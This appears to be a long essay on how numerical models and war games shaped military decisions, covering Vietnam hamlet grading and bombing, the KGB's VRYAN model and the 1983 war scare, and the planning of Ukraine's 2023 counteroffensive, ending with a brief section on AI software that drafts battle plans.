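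The second objection is less convincing. The analysts replied that it suited a conventional war such as Korea, whereas in Vietnam the enemy only had to outlast the Americans. They estimated that the enemy could keep fighting for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968. Under Lanchester's equations, the enemy's losses would depend on the number of Americans, but in Vietnam they seem to have depended more on how often the enemy chose to attack. Sending more American troops would therefore not necessarily have brought the crossover point closer.

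### Grading the hamlets

The United States and South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to measure pacification. The American adviser in each district graded every hamlet from A, the most secure, to E. The system covered about 12,000 communities and produced roughly 90,000 pages a month, according to Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017).

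The grades depended on the adviser's impressions. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they were overworked, passed the work to subordinates and raised the scores over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this inflation was widespread, because scores tended to fall during the period they studied. But two investigations in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system.

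From July 1969, a computer calculated each hamlet's grade, which advisers and their staff had previously chosen themselves. They now answered 169 monthly or quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, working with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The computer divided most of the questions among 19 groups, called submodels. In each submodel, it first treated all five grades as equally likely, then applied Bayes' rule, which makes a grade more likely if the answers are typical of hamlets with that grade.

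Suppose one question is whether the Viet Cong collected taxes in the hamlet, and the answer would be "no" in 90% of A hamlets, 70% of B, 50% of C, 20% of D and 10% of E. These percentages add up to 240, so after a "no" the probability of an A is 90/240, or 37.5%, and the probability of an E is only about 4%. The system gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E. The average score, weighted by these probabilities, rises from 3 before the answer to about 3.9 after it. The computer repeated the calculation for each question in the submodel and rounded the final average to a whole number.

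It then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. If a hamlet scored 4.7 and 4.49 in two submodels, it would round these to 5 and 4 and combine them into a 4, or B. If the second score were 4.51, it would round both to 5 and give the hamlet an A.

The calculation was less objective than it looked. Its designers got the percentages by sending questionnaires to military officers. The officers' estimates varied widely, and the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Multiplying the probabilities also treated each answer as independent evidence, although one frightened or overoptimistic informant could affect many answers.

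Air planners were among the people who used the result. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Regional commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota, and they considered a hamlet's grade along with troop positions, enemy movements and their goals for the region. They saw only the final grade, so a hamlet that had just missed an A looked the same as one in the middle of the B range.

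### Bombing on either side of a rounding line

Dell and Querubin later used this rounding to measure the effects of the bombing. Planners tended to bomb places where insurgents were already active, so a simple comparison would show more insurgents in bombed hamlets even if bombing worked. But a hamlet that scored 4.49 in a submodel was almost identical to one that scored 4.51. If the first received a lower grade and more bombs, and then developed differently, the bombing was the likely cause.

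Nobody had saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from the advisers' answers and tables of probabilities. The answers survived on computer tapes because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and the tables were in uncatalogued papers at a military base in Washington. A hamlet just above the line between A and B had about a 5% chance of being hit in a given month, compared with 10% just below it. The chance rose from 25% to 30% at the line between B and C and from about 55% to nearly 75% at the line between D and E. It did not change at the line between C and D.

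Several checks support the comparison. Hamlets on the two sides of a line were similar before they received their grades. Advisers did not know the probabilities, so they could hardly have manipulated which side a hamlet fell on. In a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody distributed them, hamlets just below a line were not bombed more than those just above it. The grade also had no immediate effect on where ground troops operated, so it seems to have mattered only through air strikes, or possibly artillery.

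For a hamlet, being just below a line raised the share of months with strikes near homes by 4.4 percentage points over the rest of the American war. The study's estimates imply that being below the line also raised the chance of having an active Viet Cong squad of local villagers by about 4.5 points. Each extra point of bombing therefore added about one point to that chance. The average hamlet had strikes in 26% of months, so that much bombing would add about 27 points to the chance of a squad. The table gives this and other effects of average bombing compared with none.

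| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Effect of bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 |
| Local guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes regularly | 70% | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |

The effects are large but imprecise. The increase in guerrilla squads could plausibly be from about 5 to 49 points, and the margin of error for the effect on attacks includes zero. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the grade affected the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about a target would have bombed it regardless of its grade, and the study does not measure whether those strikes worked.

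Most of the results come from the hamlet questionnaires, so advisers might have distorted them. But Vietnamese interviewers who surveyed residents found a similar pattern. People in hamlets that scored just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought the police less effective. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing one village made its neighbours safer, so the guerrillas had probably not just moved in from nearby.

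Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next security grade and made further bombing more likely. Planners who saw the grades fall could easily have concluded that they had not bombed enough.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between Army and Marine Corps regions. The Army relied on firepower, while the marines placed small units in villages and put more emphasis on schools, medical care and local security forces. Hamlets on the marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and their residents viewed the Americans and the South Vietnamese government more favourably. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results.

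### Where the failure lay

In a popular story, officials fed a Pentagon computer every available figure about the United States and North Vietnam, asked when America would win, and received the answer "You won in 1964!" The retired colonel Summers, in *Vietnam Lessons*, sets the story in 1969 and says it "made the rounds" of the Army. The military historian James Willbanks, who calls it apocryphal, sets it in 1967 and gives the computer's answer as 1965. Nobody has produced a record of such a calculation. The closest Nextgov found was a newspaper item from October 1967, which reported that officials wanted a single "victory index" and that intelligence chiefs had failed to devise one.

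The real computers mostly did what their designers intended, and Dell and Querubin could reproduce every rounded score from the original answers. Rounding lost information, but the main problem was that even a perfect score would have measured only how insecure a hamlet was, not whether bombing would help. A modern program could predict the next Viet Cong attack much more accurately without correcting planners' false belief about how to prevent it.

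The choice of measure did more damage. A proxy is useful only while whatever improves it also advances the real aim, as saving ships usually did in the Atlantic. In Vietnam, the body count could rise because the enemy had decided to attack, or because a unit had killed civilians or exaggerated its count. Rewarding higher counts encouraged units to do both. A count of targets struck can mislead in similar ways.

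Accurate counting would not have solved this, because the enemy could lose most of the battles and still win the war. In *On Strategy*, Summers (1982) recalls telling a North Vietnamese colonel in April 1975 that North Vietnam had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The colonel replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

Hamlet grades were closer to the political aim, and officials could have used them to test their methods. By the early 1970s, the mainframes held much of the data needed to show that bombing was backfiring. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that the system's "full exploitation may have to be left to the academic community". It took more than 40 years for academics to use the data to show that bombing had backfired.

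Leaders cannot blame everything on bad measures, because they also had access to good analysis. The Systems Analysis office had explained the flaw in attrition by May 1967, and its readers included senior commanders and White House staff. McNamara had told Johnson in October 1966 that pacification was, if anything, going backwards. Westmoreland also knew that military force alone would not secure South Vietnam. Leaders continued partly because they had no convincing alternative that Johnson would accept.

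Some of their reasons had little to do with whether the methods worked. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, argued that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because critics would find it harder to say the government had not done all it could. If that was part of the purpose, improving the hamlet scores would not have changed the decision.

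## The Soviet computer model of the balance of power

Around 1977 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, built a computer program that reduced the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union to a single number. The KGB called it VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It was meant to warn Soviet leaders when their country had become weak enough to tempt the United States to strike first.

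Most public information about the program comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report that the US government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The Board relied on secret sources and often qualified its claims with "reportedly". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, also described a large model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. But according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, he placed it in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB.

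### Scoring a superpower

Soviet officials called the overall balance of strength, which covered economics and politics as well as weapons, the "correlation of forces". In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess this balance without a computer model. The Politburo agreed, and the program began running in 1979. Its database held 40,000 elements, each with its own weight, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received a monthly report.

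The program set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The only actual score in the Board's report is 45, which it describes as a decline. Some KGB officials had expected technological progress to raise the score. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report then mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the beginning of the sentence, so it could describe a plan or only one source's opinion. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan.

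A score like this depends on the weights as much as on the data. Suppose Soviet military power is 90% of America's, its economy 40% and its technology 25%. If military power counts for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each, the Soviet score is 67, which is comfortably safe. If military power instead counts for 20% and the other two for 40% each, the score falls to 44, close to the critical threshold.

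The weights in the KGB's model remain secret, but the model reportedly used the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Factories and manpower mattered in that war because it lasted for years. A nuclear war could end before factories had built more tanks, and the Soviet Union already had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons by the late 1970s. A stagnant Soviet economy could therefore move the score towards danger even if America's ability and desire to attack had not changed.

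The thresholds also relied on the assumption that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. KGB analysts started from this belief, and the program did not test it. They had some reason to worry. American simulations later suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their wartime aims. But even about 1,500 warheads would have made an attack disastrous for the United States too. In September 1983, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, accused Washington of preparing a first strike, but wrote that only "suicides" would gamble on one, because the defender would always have enough weapons left to retaliate.

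### Looking for signs of an attack

A measure of relative strength could not show when an attack was coming, so the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for preparations for one. Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB until 1982 and then the country, announced this effort in 1981. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

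The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs for officers and their allies to watch for. Some signs are sensible, such as crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage or missile submarines leaving their base in Scotland. Others include crowded parking at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and several officials leaving a dinner early. Officers also had instructions to monitor blood banks, slaughterhouses, and sales of fine jewellery and rare paintings.

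The Board says that reports from the stations went into VRYAN's database but does not explain how they affected the score. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found no ranking or numerical weights in the lists of signs. The 40,000 weights therefore probably belonged to the comparison of national strength, while the signs of attack formed a checklist for analysts.

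Gordievsky called the reporting system a "vicious circle". Officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they supplied alarming information because Moscow wanted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. In March 1984 the London station sent a report on a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. It had taken the story from a British newspaper, but the cable reached Moscow marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters also praised a report about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. KGB reports did not usually name their sources, which made it harder for readers in Moscow to see how weak the evidence was.

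Collecting only the alarming signs can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose there are 20 independent signs, and each appears in 60% of months when a country is preparing to attack and 50% of months when it is not. In an ordinary month, about ten will appear. Each raises the odds of an attack by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, so ten raise them about sixfold. But each missing sign should multiply the odds by 40/50, or 0.8, so counting all 20 signs leaves the odds a third lower than at the start. Moscow asked officers to report even when they had found nothing, but it praised those who found something.

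Some of the signs could also be read as pointing to an attack whichever way events went. The *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), by the Stasi, the East German security service, proposed watching for either a limit on travel between West Germany and West Berlin or an increase in it. Even Western spies trying to keep to their usual routine could be suspicious, if other events suggested that they should be busier. Any large departure from normal can be informative, and the Stasi understood that its analysts first had to know what was normal. But a longer list of signs made it more likely that something on it would happen in any given week.

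The KGB knew about this problem. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Wolf (1984) recorded KGB general Lev Shapkin's warning about being deceived by the large number of signs. Shapkin wanted the list to include only steps an attacker could not avoid. But in 1986 the Stasi was still collecting as many signs as possible and had not decided which ones mattered most.

American actions made the fear worse. American warships sent aircraft towards Soviet airspace and turned them back at the last minute, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. An official US history says these operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." Some double agents whom American agencies ran against Soviet intelligence passed on material that could suggest plans for a first strike. Warsaw Pact sources also overestimated the range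 of the Pershing II, a missile the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. They believed it could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit Moscow, but its real range was 1,800 kilometres, which was not far enough.

### The Able Archer exercise

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the exercise included new procedures and a simulated rise from normal readiness to general alert. It was part of a larger series of manoeuvres that, according to the National Security Archive, had included 170 flights carrying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In February, Moscow had warned its stations that NATO might disguise an attack as an exercise.

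On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases. According to the Board, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and all flights except intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November. American intelligence did not see the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a war. The alert seems to have ended by 11 November.

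Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The National Security Archive argues that the risk of war by miscalculation was real. It cites Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, who recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert while Ogarkov monitored the exercise. A week after the exercise ended, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for real aggression. But the Archive accepts there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

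In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that Warsaw Pact officials watched the Able Archer exercise calmly and that the KGB's warning system was "nowhere near operational" at the time. East German records support his claim about the warning system. According to a summary dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said there were still no central decisions on the problem of a surprise attack. The KGB created a special division for it only in July 1984.

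Some private remarks by Soviet leaders were also calmer than their speeches. Andropov told the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans wanted to "checkmate" the Soviet Union without starting a war, but added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

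In his CIA study (1997), Fischer judged that the alert and the war scare reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. He later partly changed his mind, writing that the stark tone of the KGB's cables had "mesmerized" him and other commentators. He still thought that both sides had really feared war, but he did not think war had been a real threat.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Air force commanders had their own intelligence and seem to have moved nuclear weapons, so they may have been alarmed even though the KGB system was unfinished. But loading aircraft as a precaution is very different from deciding to attack. The evidence that part of the Soviet forces went on serious alert is stronger than the evidence that the Politburo nearly started a nuclear war. Nobody has shown that VRYAN's score affected any decision that week, and even the score for 1984 was above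 the critical threshold.

### Why the model was hard to correct

The KGB could not test its thresholds the way the Atlantic analysts could check a predicted number of U-boat sightings against what crews saw. As long as the score stayed above 40, the model predicted peace. If it had dropped to 35 and the Americans had still not attacked, the model's defenders could have said that Soviet vigilance had deterred them. And if Soviet leaders had struck first, nobody could have learned whether the Americans would have attacked. Better computers or more accurate economic data would not have helped, because the doubtful part was the belief that American superiority would lead to an attack.

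People could still change their minds. The Board thought the fear faded after 1984 mainly because the attack Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years never came. Two of the officials most suspicious of the United States had also gone, as the Politburo dismissed Ogarkov in autumn 1984 and Ustinov died that December. When a KGB officer from London mentioned the expected attack to a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend answered with a swear word.

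The scare had causes besides the computer. Andropov distrusted the Reagan administration, new American missiles were arriving, and Soviet military doctrine favoured striking first if war seemed unavoidable. Soviet leaders could have been frightened without the program. The Board suspected that a numerical score appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The program also had no power to act, unlike the language models that researchers have since put in charge of countries in simulated crises.

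American analysts made a similar mistake without a computer model. In two official estimates in 1984, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. The Board found that the analysts had explained away evidence that did not fit, and recommended that they ask how likely each possible explanation was to be true and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if an analyst in 1984 reasonably thought that the war scare was probably propaganda, it made sense to avoid provocative exercises, because treating a real fear as propaganda could have helped to start a nuclear war. The Board said that the officers running Able Archer had handled this risk correctly by instinct, because they did nothing when they saw signs of a Soviet alert.

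The Soviet Union kept looking for signs of an attack after the fear that prompted the search had passed. The KGB continued to issue monthly reports until at least April 1989, and one from September 1987 covered the elimination of NATO nuclear missiles.

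## War games and the 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive

The KGB's program compared two countries without anyone playing the Americans, whereas a war game has people playing both sides. In a tabletop game, each team decides its forces' next move, and umpires work out the result from tables, software or their own judgment. The players can surprise each other, as real enemies do. But the umpires still have to assume how well each army fights. Several days of play may also produce only one game, while Ataraxos learned Stratego from 163 million games.

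### RAND's Baltic games

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND ran a series of war games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which belong to NATO. In the 2014 and 2015 games, Russian forces always reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. The real Russian army did much worse when it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That summer, RAND researchers who had designed and run the games met to discuss why, and *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports their conclusions.

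Part of the explanation is that the games simulated a different war. In the Baltic games, Russian ground forces greatly outnumbered the defenders, especially in tanks and artillery. In Ukraine they had overwhelming superiority only in some battles. The Kremlin had also expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse, so it sent an army that was not ready for a hard fight. The games were based on the assumption that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO. The invasion of Ukraine does not refute that assumption, because a government that plans one war carelessly can still plan the next one well, and Gentile and colleagues warn against expecting Russia to repeat its mistake.

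The assumptions about supply and skill look weaker, because an army takes its problems with supply and skill to any war. Russian units in Ukraine had trouble with supplies almost from the start, so they may not have been able to sustain a dash to the Baltic capitals. They were also less well trained and equipped than the researchers had expected. Russia had shown some impressive abilities in small operations in Syria and eastern Ukraine, but its army could not reproduce them on a large scale. This makes the games' timetable doubtful, though it doesn't show that NATO could have held the Baltic states.

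### The quick victory that never came

Many experts outside RAND expected Russia to win in Ukraine within days or weeks. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that they grossly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances with remarkable certainty. The same misjudgment had led some analysts to argue for years against arming Ukraine, because they thought a war would end before the weapons could make a difference.

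Counting the troops more carefully would not have solved the problem. Some analysts, including some in Ukrainian intelligence, correctly saw that Russia had too few soldiers for a full-scale invasion, according to Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*. They wrongly inferred that Russia would probably wait until the summer or autumn and attack only in the south and east. The Kremlin thought it had enough soldiers because it was counting on its secret services to paralyse the Ukrainian state. Watling and colleagues also think the invasion came closer to success than people usually admit, so the forecasters' certainty may have been a worse error than their pessimism about Ukraine.

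One game, run by Marine Corps University in the two weeks before the invasion, did rather well. It simulated the first days of the war, and the organisers later wrote that it had predicted almost all of Russia's major movements in the first week. Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* describes how the organisers continued the game in the spring of 2022. They first assumed that Russia would gradually wear down Ukraine's army and occupy the whole country. Playing the campaign convinced them that Russia was too weak to do this, and they predicted a long stalemate. They also thought Ukraine was too weak to attack, but that autumn Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson.

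### Planning the 2023 offensive

Those victories encouraged Ukraine and its allies to plan a larger offensive, in which Ukrainian troops would drive south through the Zaporizhzhia region to the Sea of Azov and cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. Most of what the public knows about the planning comes from a two-part investigation that the Washington Post published in December 2023. It was based largely on interviews with officials, some of them anonymous.

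The first part, *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*, reports that American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight major tabletop war games. The games indicated that Ukrainian forces could reach the sea in 60 to 90 days "in the best case". *US and the West insisted on Ukraine's targeted counteroffensive*, a summary of the investigation by Mazurenko (2023), adds that Ukraine lost 30 to 40% of its soldiers and equipment in the games. American military officers were confident the attack was feasible with the troops and weapons Ukraine had, but American intelligence agencies gave it a 50-50 chance.

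Brigade commanders also rehearsed their own assaults on a computer. Before the offensive, The Washington Post visited the 47th Mechanized Brigade, whose leaders had trained at a base in Germany with KORA, a war-game simulator for NATO forces. They entered a plan, and the program showed how the Russians might respond, where the brigade could break through and where it would take losses. They started with invented enemies in foreign countries and worked up to the kind of attack they would make that summer, alongside the commanders of other brigades.

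Watling and colleagues describe the original plan in a study they wrote with the help of the Ukrainian General Staff, and which they acknowledge is not impartial. The plan called for 12 well-equipped brigades. Three would keep Russian forces busy in the east, three would break through the defences on a 30-kilometre front, three would defeat the Russians around the town of Tokmak, and three would push on towards the coast. The breakthrough was supposed to take seven days. If it did, Ukraine would have to fight only about 30% of the 105,000 Russian troops available in the area, because the rest would arrive too late.

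### From the first day to the hundredth

The 47th Brigade attacked on the night of 7 June. Its goal for the first 24 hours was the village of Robotyne, nearly nine miles away. The second part of the Post's investigation, *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, describes what went wrong much as Watling and colleagues do. A vehicle with mine-clearing equipment led each column down a narrow lane through the minefield. The Russians, on higher ground, hit that vehicle first with anti-tank missiles. The vehicles behind could not turn round in the lane, and those that tried to drive past the wreck hit mines. Russian artillery and helicopters then attacked the stalled column.

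On the fourth day Ukraine's commander, General Valery Zaluzhny, halted these assaults. From then on, soldiers advanced on foot in groups of about ten, which saved vehicles but was far slower. The brigade announced that it had taken Robotyne on 28 August, 82 days after setting out.

Accounts differ on how fast the Ukrainians advanced. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine’s counteroffensive failed*, a digest of the Post's investigation, reports that they retook 20 kilometres in 100 days. The Post's own figure is about 12 miles (19 kilometres) in almost six months. The slower pace is easier to reconcile with CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, which measured an advance of 7.6 kilometres around Robotyne between early June and late August, or about 90 metres a day. By any of these figures, the Ukrainians were still far from the Sea of Azov.

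### Why the offensive failed

Mines did the most damage at the start. The 47th's commander found a Russian map that listed more than 20,000 mines in an area about four miles square. CSIS reports that the Russians had deepened some minefields from 120 metres to 500, and the explosive charges Ukrainian engineers fired to clear a lane often did not reach the far side. The leading Ukrainian corps had only ten mine-clearing vehicles. About 60% of Ukraine's mine-clearing equipment was out of action within days.

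The two governments disagree about who was to blame for the shortage. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Ukraine had received only 15% of the items it needed to clear paths through the minefields from a distance. American officials insisted that they had sent everything they promised, including 1,500 armoured vehicles when Zaluzhny had asked for 1,000. Both could be right, because the allies may have promised less than the plan required.

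Ukrainian officials emphasized drones more, which let each side see and strike almost anything that moved near the front. But a platoon commander in the 47th told the Post that mines had been the main problem at first, and attack drones only later. Drones therefore seem to explain the long stalemate better than they explain the failure of the first four days, although they helped the Russians find the mine-clearing vehicles.

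American officers were more inclined to blame the way the Ukrainians fought, such as their failure to scout the minefields on foot. The Ukrainians had a few months to learn to combine tanks, infantry and artillery in an attack, which American troops often spend more than a year learning. About 70% of the 47th's soldiers had never been in combat, because Ukraine had kept its experienced brigades at the front over the winter. Confusion between units delayed the opening assault on the main axis until about three hours after the preparatory bombardment, so the troops advanced in daylight. Kyiv Post considers the most serious cause to be the leaders' untested assumptions about what their soldiers could do.

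Ukraine also lacked the aircraft that a NATO army would have used to protect such an attack. Watling and colleagues accept that this was a serious disadvantage but doubt that anyone could have given Ukraine an effective air force in time.

Russia's attack on the town of Avdiivka in October suggests that neither poor training nor a lack of aircraft fully explains Ukraine's difficulties. Russia sent four brigades in armoured columns, with mine-clearing vehicles in front. It had the air power that Ukraine lacked, but it too suffered severe losses and switched to attacks on foot. Many of its soldiers may also have been badly trained, so training could still be a cause, but the comparison suggests that this kind of attack had become very difficult for either army.

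The Pentagon wanted the counteroffensive to start in mid-April, before the Russians could dig in further, while Ukraine wanted more weapons and training first. Waiting helped both sides, but it probably helped Russia more. The plan's main outlines dated from September 2022, and Russia began to mobilise more soldiers that autumn. Watling and colleagues give the Ukrainian General Staff's estimates of the Russian force in Ukraine.

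| | Autumn 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 200,000 | 420,000 |
| Tanks | 930 | 1,980 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,500 | 4,450 |
| Artillery systems | 1,350 | 2,750 |

The sharpest dispute is over Ukraine's decision to attack in three directions, towards Melitopol, Berdyansk and Bakhmut, when the Americans wanted one concentrated attack towards Melitopol. CSIS finds the American criticism unpersuasive because Russia expected an attack towards Melitopol, had built its strongest defences there, and would have moved in more troops to meet a larger Ukrainian force. Watling and colleagues count the dispersal among Ukraine's errors, but their evidence partly supports CSIS. Mines and drones kept Ukrainian guns from moving forward, and the southern front had little room for more assault troops, so sending more of either would have added little force there.

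### A best case is not a forecast

A senior Ukrainian officer told the Post afterwards that war-gaming "doesn't work". The offensive's failure does not prove this, because the games estimated what Ukraine could achieve if things went well. A forecast also has to estimate how likely that is.

An attack's overall chance of success can be much lower than a war game's estimate if the game assumes conditions that may not hold. Suppose a game gives an attack an 80% chance of success if the equipment arrives, the new brigades fight as planned and the enemy does not reinforce too quickly. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three will hold about 34% of the time. If the attack has only a 10% chance of success when any condition fails, its overall chance is also about 34%. An official who quoted the 80% as a forecast would be badly wrong even if the game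 were perfectly accurate.

In Ukraine, the conditions also depended on each other. Late deliveries left less time for training and delayed the start, which gave Russia more time to lay mines. By June, Ukraine did not have the 12 fully equipped brigades that the original plan called for. Watling and colleagues think those brigades could have broken through as far as Tokmak, which is still well short of the sea. The intelligence agencies' 50-50 estimate is also consistent with the games, since a plan can have an excellent best case and an even chance of failing.

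This defence has limits. If people can blame every failure on an unmet condition, no result could count against a war game. The KGB's model had much the same problem. American officers also claimed more than success in the best case when they said the attack was feasible with the forces Ukraine actually had. CSIS says it is "unanswerable" whether more skilful assaults would have succeeded, but doubts that skill would have been enough without surprise and control of the air.

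The early losses are a partial test of the games' predictions. According to Western officials cited by CSIS, Ukraine lost as much as 20% of the weapons it sent into battle in the first two weeks. At that rate it would have lost 36% in four weeks, about what the games predicted for the whole campaign. It had also hardly advanced. Attackers probably lose the most while breaking through a minefield, so the games may have allowed for heavy losses at the start. Even so, the planners could have decided beforehand what combination of losses and ground gained would show that the best case was no longer possible.

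### What more computing could have caught

Eight games cannot cover many combinations of delivery dates, minefield depths and enemy reinforcements. A computer could have simulated the campaign thousands of times and shown which assumptions most affected the outcome. It might also have helped planners choose a start date by weighing the benefit of another month of training against the harm of giving Russia another month to dig in. Software that drafts plans could have revised the plan each time a delivery was delayed.

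But some of the worst problems were no surprise. Participants in the war games told Watling and colleagues that the games had identified minefields and Russian aircraft as major threats. A better simulation would mostly have identified the same threats. Ukraine attacked without enough protection against either. The United States sent more mine-clearing vehicles in August, but Ukrainian crews were not ready to use them until October, when the offensive was over.

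Ukraine went ahead largely for political reasons. It depended on foreign weapons, and its leaders believed that allies would stop supplying them unless they saw a path to victory. The leaders had therefore told the army to produce a plan that would win support abroad. When commanders considered calling off the offensive in July, stopping seemed politically unacceptable. The games estimated how soon Ukrainian troops could reach the sea, but Ukraine's leaders also had to weigh how not attacking would affect foreign support.

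Other errors came from numbers that Russia could change. Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, was about 70% effective early in the war. By August 2023, Russian jamming had cut the share of shells that hit the intended point to 6%, making Excalibur less accurate than an unguided shell. A model with the right figure for 2022 would have been badly wrong a year later, and more computing power would not have helped unless someone kept measuring the shell's accuracy.

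Troop quality was even harder to measure. Combat models can include it, but someone has to supply the number. The Dupuy Institute's *A Second Independent Effort to use the QJM/TNDM to Analyze the War* (2022) describes an analyst who ran a hypothetical battle from the first days of the invasion, once with the two armies equal in quality and twice with the Ukrainians rated higher. He did this after the Ukrainians had shown how well they could defend, but in 2023 nobody had seen the new brigades fight. Quality could also vary enormously within one campaign. In one action that summer, 15 Ukrainians drove 88 Russians from their position.

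Once planners realised they could not carry out the original plan, they hoped a violent first attack would make the Russians panic, as the planners thought had happened around Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues believe the Russians lost there because they had too few soldiers, which was no longer true in 2023. The Kharkiv collapse fits both explanations, so no amount of computing could have shown which was right from that case alone.

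Some Russian soldiers were nervous in June 2023, after weeks of hearing about NATO's heavy weapons. Then videos of burning Western vehicles spread among them, and their confidence began to recover. Ukrainian troops waiting to attack lost some confidence. A model would have had to predict the result of the first week's fighting before it could predict either side's morale in the second week.

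## AI that drafts battle plans

Before the 2023 offensive, Ukraine and its allies tested their plan in eight tabletop war games. Software can now draft hundreds of alternative plans in minutes. In an American experiment in 2025, the best program made far fewer mistakes than military personnel working on the same problems. These programs plan missions someone else has chosen, so their successes are mostly tactical.

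### How a staff builds a plan

A course of action is one candidate plan that a military staff offers its commander. It sets out which units will do what, in what order, by which routes and with what support. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps. In the first, mission analysis, the staff works out what its orders require, what forces it has and what limits apply. It then develops several courses of action, tests them in war games or simulations, and helps the commander choose one.

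Intelligence officers study the terrain and the enemy's forces to predict what the enemy will do. The staff's plans depend heavily on this prediction. Park and colleagues warn that if it is wrong, the chosen plan may miss its objective and put troops in greater danger.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what planning software can do. A bomber can fly 3,000 miles without refuelling. It can fly directly to its target past two missile launchers, or take a detour past only one. Each launcher has a 20% chance of shooting the bomber down, or 10% if another aircraft jams the launcher's radar.

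| Plan | Round trip | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no support | 2,400 miles | 64% |
| Direct, with jamming | 2,400 miles | 81% |
| Detour, no support | 3,600 miles | Not enough fuel |
| Detour, with a tanker | 3,600 miles | 80% |
| Detour, with a tanker and jamming | 3,600 miles | 90% |

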